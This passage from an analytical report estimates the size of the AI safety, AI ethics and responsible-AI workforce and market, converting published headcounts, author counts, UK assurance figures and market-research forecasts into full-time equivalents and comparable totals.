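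One commenter tried to estimate the gap from McAleese's revisions. The 2022 post put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, while the 2025 post put it above 100. The commenter reasoned that if each update finds people who had already been working on safety for years, the latest count must be missing people too, and suggested that the true number was 50% to 100% higher. For the technical table, that would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs, and a total of 1,400 to 1,700. But McAleese pointed out that much of the revision could come from the new assumption that organizations never change size, which raises the early figures even if nobody was missed. The commenter's argument therefore gives more support to a higher total in general than to any specific figure.

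Whether to count trainees could also change the total a lot. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice the whole 2025 count. Most fellowships are short, though. If each lasted three months, the fellows would add 500 to 625 FTEs. Hilton's estimate leaves trainees out, which is sensible for measuring experienced staff. Someone measuring research output would want to include them, because fellows write papers too.

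### Newer estimates

The newer 80,000 Hours estimate of "a few thousand" people is a judgment, not a row-by-row count. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the 80,000 Hours article that gives the estimate, notes that not all of these people work on the risk that AI systems will seek power for themselves. The article also cites the earlier estimate of 300 for 2022, but the two figures don't establish that the field has grown tenfold. The 300 figure predates Hilton's revision, and the newer estimate covers a wider range of risks and counts people instead of FTEs.

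Estimates of how many people work on misalignment alone, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, are also unsettled. 80,000 Hours has elsewhere put the number working on alignment and control at around 1,000. Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, was "pretty confident" from knowing the organizations that the number working on misalignment was in the thousands and not the tens of thousands. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, but that nobody had published them.

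The most promising update is a spring 2026 project for MATS, a research training program, to find every organization working on AI safety and estimate its headcount and annual spending. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes the project but leaves the results for a formal report, which MATS was expected to publish later in the year. With both figures for each organization, an analyst could check one against the other. An organization with 40 staff and a budget of $1 million, for example, probably has mostly part-timers or volunteers. But the project relied almost entirely on public information, so it is likely to have the same trouble as McAleese in counting safety staff inside large companies.

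### The missing count of ethics researchers

Nobody appears to have published a comparable headcount for AI ethics, with a list of organizations and an FTE estimate for each. Without one, readers cannot tell from headcounts alone how much larger a combined field would be.

Conference attendance, such as the figure of more than 450 for FAccT's 2018 meeting, is the simplest substitute, but a poor one. It counts full-time researchers, students, company lawyers and people who are just curious about the subject equally. It also misses many full-time ethicists who don't attend in a given year, especially if the meeting is on another continent. Adding attendance at AIES would count some people twice.

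Authorship is a better basis for counting, because an author has done at least some of the work. But counting only authors at FAccT and AIES would miss most of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's data, including many on privacy.

Roytburg and Miller's collection covers more conferences. Its repeat authors include 1,003 who wrote only on ethics and 2,328 with some work in both fields. To turn these into FTEs, an analyst has to guess how much of their time goes to each field:

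ethics FTEs = (ethics-only authors × share of time) + (mixed authors × share of time on ethics)

The table uses three pairs of made-up time shares and applies the same shares to the 1,233 repeat authors who wrote only on safety.

| Time of single-field authors | Time of mixed authors on each field | Ethics FTEs | Safety FTEs | Both ÷ safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 484 | 541 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 25% | 1,084 | 1,199 | 1.9 |
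| 75% | 40% | 1,683 | 1,856 | 1.9 |

The number of ethics FTEs more than triples from the first row to the last, so authorship is a weak guide to the size of the field. The ratio between ethics and safety FTEs hardly changes, because the same guesses apply to both fields. It would change if ethics and safety researchers spent different shares of their time on research.

The ratio also depends on Roytburg and Miller's broad definition of safety. Silva and Oduro's narrower definition roughly doubled the ratio for papers, to 3.9, and would probably raise the ratio for people too. Under either definition, adding academic ethics researchers seems to multiply the size of the field by about two to four. The evidence does not support a multiple of ten or more for this part of the broad count.

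Counting authors misses people who work on AI ethics but don't publish at these conferences. Staff at DAIR or Data & Society, for example, may spend a year on a report, a campaign or evidence to a legislature. To include them, someone would have to count people at ethics organizations as McAleese did at safety organizations, starting with a written rule that applies to both lists. The rule would have to treat AI Now and DAIR the same way and assign each person's time to only one field, so that the Leverhulme Centre's 25 FTEs were not counted in full in both.

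## Adding corporate responsible-AI and assurance staff

Lists of safety organizations and collections of conference papers miss most of the people who work on AI ethics inside companies. Some check their employer's AI systems, and others work for suppliers that sell such checks. They may well outnumber academic ethicists, but the published figures mix full-time specialists with people who spend a few hours a month on the subject.

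### What these staff do

Suppose a software company wants to sell a tool that ranks job applicants. Before the release, its responsible-AI staff would probably write an impact assessment, which describes who the tool could harm and how the company plans to prevent that harm. They might test whether the tool scores applicants differently by race or sex, much as the hiring researcher does at her university. They would also tell customers in the documentation where the tool is unreliable. If the company had customers in Europe, someone would have to work out which parts of the EU AI Act apply.

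That last job can occupy many people for a short time. The Act's ban on practices such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behavior or character, took effect in February 2025. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the company sent its engineering teams a questionnaire to find systems that might break the ban, and experts followed up on unclear answers. Other staff rewrote customer contracts and the guidance for salespeople. The work involved lawyers, engineers and policy specialists, many of whom presumably had other regular jobs.

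Reviewing new products is steadier work. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Over the same period, the company reviewed more than 450 "sensitive uses", meaning those that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. A tool that ranks job applicants would very likely need a sensitive-use review.

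Assurance providers do similar work for their customers. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, interviewed providers and found services ranging from light advice to checks at every stage of an AI system's life. Some providers look mainly at accuracy and others at ethical questions such as bias. A count of work that prevents harm would include bias audits, but might leave out a test of whether a sales forecast is accurate enough to be worth buying.

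A few of these staff do work that even a narrow safety count might include. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, ran more than 100 operations in 2025. The company's rules for its most advanced models also now cover loss of control. Leaving out everyone with "responsible AI" in their job title would therefore miss some work on catastrophic risk.

### Britain's 12,572 assurance employees

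The largest published headcount is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's figure of 12,572 employees at Britain's 524 assurance suppliers, which together produce £1.01 billion in GVA. The department divides these firms into four types:

- 84 specialized companies, which sell assurance as part of their core business
- 225 AI developers
- 182 diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other things
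- 33 in-house adopters, which use AI and do assurance work themselves

The department commissioned the estimate from the consultancy Frontier Economics. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement website, lists what appears to be the contract, worth £159,725 and running from November 2023 to March 2024. A report from Imperial College London dates Frontier's assessment to May 2024. The figures therefore probably describe the market around the start of 2024, although the department published them in November 2024.

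The department's main report does not specify whether the 12,572 figure covers everyone at the 524 firms or only the people who work on assurance, and it leaves the economic assessment to an annex by Frontier. But it gives the share of the assurance workforce at specialized firms and AI developers as 96%, which is enough for a rough check.

| Type of firm | Firms | Employees | Employees per firm |
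|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized companies and AI developers | 309 | about 12,070 | 39 |
| Diversified firms and in-house adopters | 215 | about 500 | 2 |

A diversified firm could be a consultancy with thousands of employees in Britain, so an average of two or three people per firm is far too low to include all staff. Frontier probably counted only the employees it linked to assurance, or estimated their number from some measure of the firms' activity.

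It is harder to tell how Frontier counted the AI developers' staff. If GVA per employee is the same across the market, about £80,000, the specialized companies' £0.36 billion would imply about 4,500 employees, or 53 per company, leaving about 7,600 for the developers, or 34 each. That average is too low for Frontier to have counted all the staff of many large developers, but it might have done so for small ones. If it did, the total includes engineers who build AI products and rarely test them for anyone else. An analyst should check the annex for how Frontier handled the developers before treating the 12,572 as FTEs.

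Another British study avoids this problem by counting roles. The UK government's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* estimates that 93 specialist software security providers employ 7,960 FTEs "specifically in cyber security roles". This excludes the firms' accountants, for example, and engineers who work on something else. Researchers repeating the assurance study could ask firms the same question about assurance roles.

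Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* describes the £1.01 billion as the contribution of "AI assurance activities" to the economy. That wording suggests Frontier meant to measure the activity rather than whole companies, at least for GVA. The employee figure could reasonably be treated the same way, but under either approach, some staff, such as a firm's finance director, do not work on assurance full time.

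The number of firms is also uncertain. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the figure of 524 companies, with about 12,500 employees, but also says the 2024 analysis found 161 "UK-based assurance firms". The roadmap does not explain the smaller number, which may leave out suppliers with headquarters abroad. Dividing 12,500 employees by 161 firms gives about 78 people per firm, but that average is meaningless if most of the employees work for the other 363 companies.

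The department compares its 84 specialized companies with 17 in a 2023 government study and concludes that this part of the market has grown significantly. New companies probably explain some of the increase, but the 2023 study covered the whole AI sector, so a study devoted to assurance might have found companies it missed.

The British total hardly overlaps with the lists of safety organizations, because the department left out universities and non-profits. The 50 people McAleese counted at the government's AI Security Institute would not be among the 12,572 either. Overlap is most likely at AI developers. If Google DeepMind is one of the 225, its safety researchers could appear in both counts.

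### Microsoft's 400

Microsoft has published headcounts for its responsible-AI staff. In 2023 it had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023). A year later, the company reported 400 in its first transparency report, more than half of them full time. The additional people included existing employees as well as new hires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024).

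Converting these figures to FTEs requires guessing about everyone else's time. The next table uses two guesses and counts "more than half" as 200 people.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 350 | 400 |
| Full time | 129 | 200 |
| FTEs if the others spend 10% of their time on it | 151 | 220 |
| FTEs if the others spend 50% of their time on it | 240 | 300 |

The headcount grew by 14%, but the number of full-time staff grew by at least 55%, so looking only at the headcount would miss most of the growth in full-time staff.

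The higher guess for 2024 matches the estimate of 300 FTEs in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The center compared this figure with an outside estimate that Microsoft had 7,133 AI employees in March 2023, and concluded that at most 4% of the company's AI workforce was working on responsible AI. The share could be lower, because some responsible-AI staff are lawyers or policy specialists who may not be among the 7,133.

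The British assurance figure looks high by comparison. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* estimated AI-related employment at 86,139. If all 12,572 assurance employees were in that total, they would make up about 15% of it, more than three times Microsoft's share. Some difference is expected because assurance firms sell to banks and drug companies as well as AI companies, but a gap this large is another reason to suspect that many of the 12,572 work on assurance only part of the time.

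One large company can have a responsible-AI workforce of the same order of magnitude as the whole field of existential-risk work in 2022. Microsoft's figure of 400 people matches the 2022 estimate of 400 people working on existential risk from AI only by coincidence. The 2022 estimate is in FTEs, while Microsoft's 400 people probably come to between 220 and 300 FTEs. The two groups also do different work, since most product reviews have nothing to do with human extinction.

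The figure of 400 should not be used as a current figure. The governance section of Microsoft's 2025 report describes the program's structure, from vice presidents who are accountable for their divisions to "champions" in product teams, but gives no headcount. The section on people and processes in the 2026 report gives none either.

The 2026 report contains other numbers that someone might mistake for a headcount. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for building and using AI. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on threats to AI agents, and 99% of employees completed a course on business conduct that includes responsible AI. An estimate of Microsoft's responsible-AI workforce could range from about 80 to more than 100,000, depending on which activity is used to count people.

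Workload gives another way to estimate staff numbers. Suppose that each of the 450 sensitive-use reviews takes ten working days and each of the 2,500 generative AI reviews takes one. That makes 7,000 days, or about 32 FTEs at 220 working days a year. Even if every review took three times as long, the total would be only about 95 FTEs. An estimate based on reviews alone would therefore miss most of the 400 people, who must have been doing other work, such as research, building test tools, or helping product teams before a review.

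### Privacy and compliance staff with new duties

Few companies have a program as large as Microsoft's, and most companies in IBM's survey had no dedicated AI ethics team. People who already handle privacy, risk or legal compliance often do the work instead.

The best evidence about corporate responsible-AI and assurance staff comes from the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. It was produced by the IAPP, a professional association that began with privacy specialists, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. For the report, the IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024. AI governance means the policies, roles and checks that an organization uses to control how it builds and uses AI. Of the organizations in the survey, 77% were working on AI governance, including 30% of those that did not yet use AI.

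Half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, and 59% of privacy teams were gaining responsibility for AI governance. Companies typically gave the work to existing staff first, and later hired or promoted senior managers for it. They commonly added questions about AI to their existing privacy risk assessment forms.

A privacy officer who fills in one of these longer forms may work only a few extra hours a month. If the company changes her title to "head of privacy and AI governance", a search of job titles would count her as a new AI governance worker. A count of new jobs would miss her, even though she does some AI governance work. To count her properly, an analyst needs to know how much of her time the AI questions take.

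AI duties can spread while the workforce shrinks. ISACA (2026), an association of IT audit and governance specialists, found that the median size of privacy teams fell from eight people in 2025 to five in 2026. Suppose a team that shrank by this much had no AI duties in 2025, and each of the five people left in 2026 spent a fifth of their time on AI. A count of people with AI duties would rise from zero to five, while the company would have gained one full-time equivalent of AI work and lost three employees.

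The IAPP's 77% cannot be multiplied by the number of companies worldwide to get a total. About 72% of the respondents worked for organizations with at least 1,000 employees, whereas most businesses are tiny. People who work on digital governance are also more likely to answer a survey about it. The IAPP sent its next governance survey, described in its *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025), to its own members, and the report left details such as team size to later publications.

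Even a perfect sample of companies would give only the share doing the work. To estimate headcount, the survey would also have to ask how many people do it and for how many hours a week. IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* covered more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries and was the first in its series to include salaries for AI governance. This suggests that AI governance is becoming a recognized profession, but the number of respondents doesn't show how many people do the job.

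The assurance profession is hard to count because it has no clear boundary, at least in Britain. The government's 2025 roadmap says it is unclear which combination of skills assurance professionals need, and proposes a group of organizations to work toward a code of ethics and eventually a certification or registration scheme. A register would make counting easier, as it does for dentists, but it would leave out anyone who did the work without registering.

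### When a company closes a team

A company can close its ethics team while adding responsible-AI staff, so a closure alone is not strong evidence that the field is shrinking. Microsoft dissolved its Ethics and Society team in 2023. In the announcement confirming the closure, it also promised to hire more responsible-AI staff and assign more existing employees to the work full time. Its responsible-AI headcount rose from 350 to 400 over roughly the following year.

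The closure of one team is poor evidence about how many people at a company do responsible-AI work. The closure may still have done harm despite the increase, because a team that can question a product's whole design may do something that champions inside the product group cannot, especially if the champions report to the person who wants to release the product.

A made-up example shows how far the measures can diverge. A company closes a ten-person ethics team, lays off four people and moves the other six into product groups, where they spend half their time on ethics. It also names 20 of its engineers responsible-AI champions and gives each 5% of the week for the role.

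| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated teams | 1 | 0 |
| People with a responsible-AI role | 10 | 26 |
| FTEs | 10 | 4 |

A critic and the company could both accurately describe the same change, the critic by saying that the company had abolished its ethics team and the company by saying that it had more than doubled the number of people working on responsible AI. The FTE figure is the best guide to the amount of work, although it doesn't measure how much influence the staff have.

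Bloomberg Law describes Microsoft's closure as part of layoffs that also cut deeply into trust and safety teams at companies including Meta and Google. These teams mostly deal with harmful content and behavior on online platforms. Some of their work concerns AI, such as detecting fake images, but an analyst should subtract from a responsible-AI total only the lost jobs that the total had included.

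### Adding the groups together

An analyst can combine these groups with the safety organizations and academic ethicists from the previous section. The formula is:

N = sum over all groups (people × share of time × inclusion weight) − overlap

Multiplying the number of people by their share of time converts headcount to full-time equivalents (FTEs). The inclusion weight, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of that time spent on work that fits the boundary rule. For example, a lawyer who spends one day a week on AI policy, half of it on work that fits the rule, adds 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 FTE. Subtracting the overlap avoids double counting.

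The table below shows the count with three different weights for everyone outside the safety organizations. A weight of 0.05 suits a count centered on existential risk, if a twentieth of the other groups' work helps to prevent catastrophe. A weight of 0.5 suits a count of work that prevents harm, if half of these groups' work has other purposes, such as improving a product's accuracy. A weight of 1 suits a broad count that includes all their work. The weights are assumptions, chosen to show how much the estimate can vary.

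The starting figures are McAleese's 1,100 FTEs, the previous section's middle estimate of 1,084 ethics FTEs among academic authors, and the published headcounts for Microsoft and Britain. The 65% for Microsoft is the midpoint of the two guesses above, and the 50% for the British suppliers is just a guess.

| Group | People | Share of time | FTEs | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
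| Safety organizations | – | – | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Academic ethics authors | 3,331 | about 33% | 1,084 | 54 | 542 | 1,084 |
| Microsoft's responsible-AI staff | 400 | 65% | 260 | 13 | 130 | 260 |
| British assurance suppliers | 12,572 | 50% | 6,286 | 314 | 3,143 | 6,286 |
| Overlap | – | – | −120 | −6 | −60 | −120 |
| **Total** | | | | **1,475** | **4,855** | **8,610** |

The allowance of 120 FTEs for overlap is generous. It consists of the 60 FTEs at ethics-leaning organizations on McAleese's list (whose staff may also be academic authors), 30 at Google DeepMind, and 30 for Microsoft employees who might also be in the British figure. The safety organizations keep their full weight, so the overlap is subtracted from the second entry, at that group's weight.

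The low weight gives a total 1.3 times the safety count, the middle weight 4.4 times and the high weight 7.8 times. An analyst can find which input affects the total most by starting from the middle total of 4,855 and changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | Range tried | Lowest total | Highest total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for British suppliers | 0.05 to 1 | 2,026 | 7,998 | 5,972 |
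| Share of time for British suppliers | 25% to 100% | 3,284 | 7,998 | 4,714 |
| Weight for academic authors | 0.05 to 1 | 4,367 | 5,397 | 1,030 |
| FTEs for academic authors | 484 to 1,683 | 4,555 | 5,155 | 600 |
| Overlap before weighting | 0 to 240 FTEs | 4,795 | 4,915 | 120 |
| Share of time for Microsoft's staff | 55% to 75% | 4,835 | 4,875 | 40 |

The estimate depends most on the weight given to the British suppliers, and next on their share of time. Overlap makes little difference here, though analysts often worry about it. Microsoft's staff count makes almost no difference, even though it is one of the best-known figures.

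The errors can also compound. The total is about 1,290 if every time share and weight is at its lowest, and about 15,500 if they are all at their highest. The same published headcounts can therefore give an estimate of the combined field from 1.2 to 14 times the size of the safety organizations alone.

This total is still only partial, because it combines worldwide figures for safety organizations and academic authors with assurance staff in one country and responsible-AI staff at one company. The department's comparison with other countries gives a rough upper limit for some of the missing staff. The department found that Britain's assurance market was larger, relative to its economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France. Those three economies together are about ten times the size of Britain's, so if their assurance firms employ about as many people per pound of GVA as British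 ones do, the three countries should have fewer than about 126,000 assurance employees between them.

At the ceiling, and if assurance took up half of everyone's time, those countries would add about 63,000 FTEs, bringing the broad total to about 71,500, or 65 times the count for safety organizations. If their markets were a quarter as large as Britain's relative to their economies, the total would be about 24,000, or 22 times the safety count. A broad worldwide count of people is therefore probably more than ten times the narrow one, mainly because it includes assurance employees.

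A hundredfold difference is harder to reach because it would take about 110,000 FTEs, more than the ceiling for the three countries. In-house staff could make up the shortfall. For example, 20,000 companies with two FTEs each would add 40,000. Nobody appears to have counted these employees worldwide, so a hundredfold difference remains possible, but the published headcounts do not establish it.

An analyst with a small budget could improve the estimate most by asking a random sample of Britain's 225 AI developers how many FTEs they have in assurance roles. Even 30 good answers would narrow the range for the share of time. A survey can't settle the weight, which depends partly on which work the analyst decides to count, so any total should appear with the unweighted FTEs for each group.

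## Reading "responsible AI" market figures

Most of the dollar figures for responsible AI come from market research firms, which estimate how much customers pay for products and services in a category. Their estimates for 2026 range from $1.3 billion to $2.72 billion, and one firm expects sales of almost $69 billion by 2035. Because these figures measure sales, they leave out most of the people counted in the previous two sections.

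The Business Research Company's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Global Market Report 2026* defines a market's value as the revenue enterprises earn from selling goods and services in it. The firm uses "factory gate" values, meaning what a product's developer receives, and excludes resales. So if a consultancy buys a monitoring tool and resells it to a bank, the tool is counted once.

Market figures measure sales, so the hiring researcher would add nothing to one, because nobody buys her results. A company that ran the same résumé test for an employer would add its fee. MarketsandMarkets' *Responsible AI Market* (2026) describes this kind of business in New York City, where Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The work of Microsoft's responsible-AI staff counts only if customers pay for it. The £1.01 billion for Britain's assurance suppliers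 isn't comparable with a market figure, because it is gross value added (GVA), not sales.

### How firms build a market figure

To build a figure from below, a firm lists the companies that sell products in the category and adds up what each one earns from them:

market size = sum over vendors (total revenue × share of revenue from the category)

The research firm Futurum starts with categories that don't overlap, adds up the revenue of named vendors and then makes a forecast.

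If a small company sells only bias audits, all its revenue counts as responsible AI, but the amount is hard to find because private companies rarely publish it. For a very large company, the main difficulty is deciding what share of revenue to count. The Business Research Company names Apple, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the major companies in the market, although all four earn their money mainly from other things. If a vendor has revenue of $300 billion and an analyst attributes 0.1% of it to responsible AI, the vendor adds $300 million to the market estimate. At 1%, it adds $3 billion, which is more than any of these research firms' 2026 estimates of the global responsible-AI market.

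To build a figure from above, a firm starts with a larger market and estimates the category's share of it:

market size = larger market × category's share

The result depends on which larger market the firm chooses. According to Forrester's *Global Cybersecurity Spending To Exceed $300B By 2029*, spending on AI software will grow by 21.2% a year from $74.3 billion in 2024, which implies about $109 billion in 2026. Gartner puts AI software at $458 billion in 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026). A 1% share for responsible AI would be worth $1.1 billion on Forrester's total and $4.6 billion on Gartner's.

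MarketsandMarkets lists both methods in its table of contents, along with interviews and a step for comparing the results. Its report is still available only for pre-order, and The Business Research Company's report costs at least $4,490. Many people who quote these figures have probably read only the free summaries, which give totals without the vendor revenues or shares behind them.

### Forecasts that help to make a market

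Pollock and Williams (2010) studied Gartner for several years. *The business of expectations* calls firms like Gartner "promissory organisations" because their research helps shape the markets it describes. Moore's law is a well-known prediction that had this effect. It held that microchips would keep getting more powerful at a steady rate, and chipmakers believed it and paid for the research that made it true.

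Something similar could happen with responsible AI. A software company that reads a forecast of 39% annual growth in "AI governance" has good reason to add a few AI features to its privacy tool and rename it. The next market estimate may then include the tool's sales, even if its customers pay the same as before. Part of the growth in these forecasts could come from relabeling, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

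Pollock and Williams disagree that any forecast will come true if enough people believe it, and they object to treating analysts' predictions as arbitrary, because that ignores the work that goes into them. They point out that it is harder to hold anyone to a long-range prediction. A client can compare a 2026 estimate with vendors' accounts next year, but by 2035 few people will remember who predicted $69 billion. Their evidence comes from Gartner, whose clients rely on its advice when they buy technology. Lesser-known publishers probably have less influence on buyers and fewer clients who would notice a bad forecast.

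### What each product definition includes

The firms use similar labels for different sets of products:

- The Business Research Company includes software, services and hardware. The hardware includes secure data storage and processors for local devices.
- MarketsandMarkets includes governance platforms, bias audits, monitoring, red-teaming, "guardrails" that block a model's unwanted outputs, and tools for finding AI systems that staff use without approval. It leaves out general compliance software with no AI features.
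- Stratistics MRC's *Responsible AI Solutions Market Forecasts to 2034* covers software and services for reducing bias, explaining models, protecting privacy and monitoring AI systems.
- The firm Knowledge Sourcing, whose forecast appears in MarketPublishers' *Responsible AI Market* (2026), includes software tools and services such as consulting.
- Cervicorn Consulting's *Responsible AI Market* covers software and services, and divides sales by use, such as compliance reporting, fraud detection and personalization.
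- Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) covers AI governance alone. The platforms keep an inventory of a company's AI systems, collect evidence for regulators and enforce policies while the systems run.
- Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* covers off-the-shelf governance software, which leaves out consulting and software that companies build for themselves.

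Cervicorn's definition is the most puzzling. Cervicorn assigns 54% of sales to fraud detection, personalization, clinical decisions, recruitment, and robots and other autonomous systems. This category is reasonable if it covers tools for checking such systems, but if it covers the systems themselves, over half of this "responsible AI" market is ordinary AI. Stratistics also defines the market loosely, since it lists a new range of IBM storage hardware among the market's key developments.

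None of the free summaries gives an amount for work on catastrophic risk. Red-teaming and guardrails come closest, but companies mostly buy them to stop a chatbot from leaking data or insulting customers. An analyst can't split these totals into safety and ethics the way Silva and Oduro split papers.

### The published figures

The table shows what each firm claims. CAGR is the compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate at which a starting figure would grow to reach a later one.

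| Firm | Market | 2026 | Later forecast | Stated CAGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Business Research Company | Responsible AI | $2.72 billion | $10.15 billion by 2030 | 39.0% |
| Stratistics MRC | Responsible AI | $2.29 billion | $45.60 billion by 2034 | 45.3% |
| Cervicorn Consulting | Responsible AI | $2.09 billion | $68.93 billion by 2035 | 47.6% |
| Knowledge Sourcing | Responsible AI | $1.3 billion | $3.2 billion by 2031 | 19.7% |
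| MarketsandMarkets | Responsible AI | – | $17.25 billion by 2032 | 37% |
| Gartner | AI governance | $0.492 billion | over $1 billion by 2030 | – |
| Forrester | AI governance software | – | $15.8 billion by 2030 | 30% |

A reader can check any growth rate in the table with this formula:

CAGR = (later figure ÷ starting figure)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

MarketsandMarkets forecasts that the market will grow from $1.92 billion in 2025 to $17.25 billion in 2032. That is an 8.98-fold increase over seven years, or 36.8% a year, which rounds to the stated 37%. MarketsandMarkets describes the rate as running "from 2026 to 2032", and anyone who took that to mean six years of growth from $1.92 billion would get 44%.

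The other responsible-AI rows also pass, although Cervicorn's rate comes out at 47.5% instead of 47.6%. Passing means only that the firm did its arithmetic correctly, so a firm that guessed the starting figure and the growth rate would also pass.

Forrester's forecast of $15.8 billion in 2030 allows a second check. Growth of 30% a year for six years multiplies a figure by 4.8, so the forecast implies about $3.3 billion in 2024. Forrester also expects governance to take 7% of AI software spending in 2030. Extending its AI software forecast by one year gives about $235 billion for 2030, and $15.8 billion is 6.7% of that, which is consistent with the expected 7%.

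Forrester's 2030 figure for the AI governance market is almost 16 times the $1 billion that Gartner expects the market to pass that year. Much of the gap is probably due to the two firms defining the market differently. Forrester expects governance products for models, data, privacy and cybersecurity to merge, so it may include products that Gartner puts in other categories. Gartner separately forecasts $51 billion for AI cybersecurity in 2026, and moving 1% of that into governance would double its governance figure for that year.

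### Comparing forecasts in the same year

The later forecasts for responsible AI in the table run from $3.2 billion to $68.93 billion, but they are for five different years. The next table uses each firm's own growth rate to fill in the missing years. The 2035 column extends four of the forecasts beyond the years they cover, so those four figures show only how large the market would be if the same growth continued.

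| Firm | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Business Research Company | $2.7 billion | $10.2 billion | $53 billion |
| Stratistics MRC | $2.3 billion | $10.2 billion | $66 billion |
| Cervicorn Consulting | $2.1 billion | $9.9 billion | $69 billion |
| MarketsandMarkets | $2.6 billion | $9.2 billion | $44 billion |
| Knowledge Sourcing | $1.3 billion | $2.7 billion | $6.6 billion |

The 2030 figures for four of the five firms are similar, with the highest about a tenth larger than the lowest. Their published forecasts differ almost sevenfold, mostly because they end in different years. For example, Stratistics forecasts $45.60 billion for 2034, and Cervicorn's growth rate implies $46.7 billion for the same year, but Cervicorn's published forecast is $68.93 billion because it is for a later year.

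The agreement between the firms' estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. The firms may have looked at each other's published figures, and only one of them includes hardware, so they are unlikely to all be right about the same market.

Growth rates explain the differences that remain. The gap between two forecasts changes every year by the same factor:

later ratio = starting ratio × ((1 + first growth rate) ÷ (1 + second growth rate))^years

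In 2026, The Business Research Company's figure is 2.1 times Knowledge Sourcing's. Its annual growth rate is 39%, compared with 19.7% for Knowledge Sourcing, so the ratio grows by 16% a year and reaches 3.8 in 2030 and 8 in 2035. Even a smaller difference in growth rates can reverse the order of two estimates. MarketsandMarkets starts about a quarter above Cervicorn, but Cervicorn's growth rate is almost 11 percentage points higher, and by 2035 its figure is more than 50% higher than MarketsandMarkets'.

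Two forecasts for AI governance show the same effect. MarketsandMarkets' *AI Governance Market* (2025) estimates the market at $891 million in 2024 and projects growth of 45.3% a year, to $5.78 billion in 2029. A forecast sold by GII, a reseller of market reports, gives a higher 2024 figure of $1.11 billion but projects growth of only 7.63% a year. That brings the market to about $1.6 billion in 2029, less than a third of the MarketsandMarkets figure.

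Anyone who needs a market figure for the present field should therefore use a 2026 estimate. The 2035 figures mostly reflect how long a firm expects rapid growth to last, and nobody has good evidence about that.

### A misleading multiplication

Someone who finds these totals too small might start instead from the 7% of AI spending that went to AI ethics in the IBM Institute for Business Value's survey. Gartner's November 2026 forecast puts world AI spending at $4.05 trillion in 2027, up 47.5%, which implies $2.746 trillion in 2026. Multiplying the two gives:

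7% × $2.746 trillion = $192 billion

That is about 70 times the largest 2026 estimate for responsible AI, and enough to pay 960,000 full-time staff at $200,000 each. The previous section's broad count was only about 71,500 FTEs, even using the upper limit for assurance workers abroad.

The main problem is that the percentage and the total describe different budgets. IBM asked executives what share of their organization's AI spending went to ethics. Gartner's total covers AI spending by all buyers, and $1.563 trillion of it, or 57%, is for infrastructure. Gartner (2026) explained in May that infrastructure includes servers, chips, networks and devices, and that technology companies have driven most AI spending so far. Gartner (2025) also counted AI built into smartphones and PCs. If a bank spends 7% of its AI budget on ethics, we can't infer what share of a cloud company's server spending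 or a consumer's phone purchase goes to ethics.

The result also changes for reasons unrelated to ethics. In January, Gartner (2026) forecast AI spending of $2.528 trillion for the year. By November, its forecast had risen by $218 billion, and about 90% of the increase was for infrastructure. The multiplication would add $15 billion to estimated AI ethics spending, more than five times the largest estimate of the responsible-AI market, mainly because companies were buying more servers at higher prices.

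Leaving out infrastructure lowers the estimate to $83 billion, but this still assumes that 7% of the remaining spending goes to ethics. The 7% appears to be a simple average across organizations, which can be very different from the share of their combined AI spending. Suppose one company spends $100 million on AI and 2% of that on ethics, while another spends $1 million on AI and 12% of that on ethics. The average share is 7%, but together they spend $2.12 million of $101 million on ethics, or 2.1%. If large spenders devote a smaller share to ethics, multiplying total spending by 7% gives too high a figure.

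IBM also has an interest in a high figure, since it sells a governance platform that, according to MarketsandMarkets, costs at least $100,000 a year. IBM's survey found that organizations in the top quarter for ethics spending, at 10% or more of AI spending, credited AI with 34% higher operating profit in 2023 than those in the bottom quarter. IBM acknowledges that ethics spending explains only a modest part of the benefit from AI, and that companies with more AI experience may do better at both, but readers could still conclude that spending more on ethics pays for itself. This doesn't show that the 7% is wrong, but executives had to estimate spending that few companies record as a separate expense.

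A better calculation starts from IT budgets, using the survey's figure of 10% to 12% for AI's share. Gartner (2026) forecast in July that world IT spending would reach $6.37 trillion in 2026:

7% × 10% to 12% × $6.37 trillion = $45 billion to $53 billion

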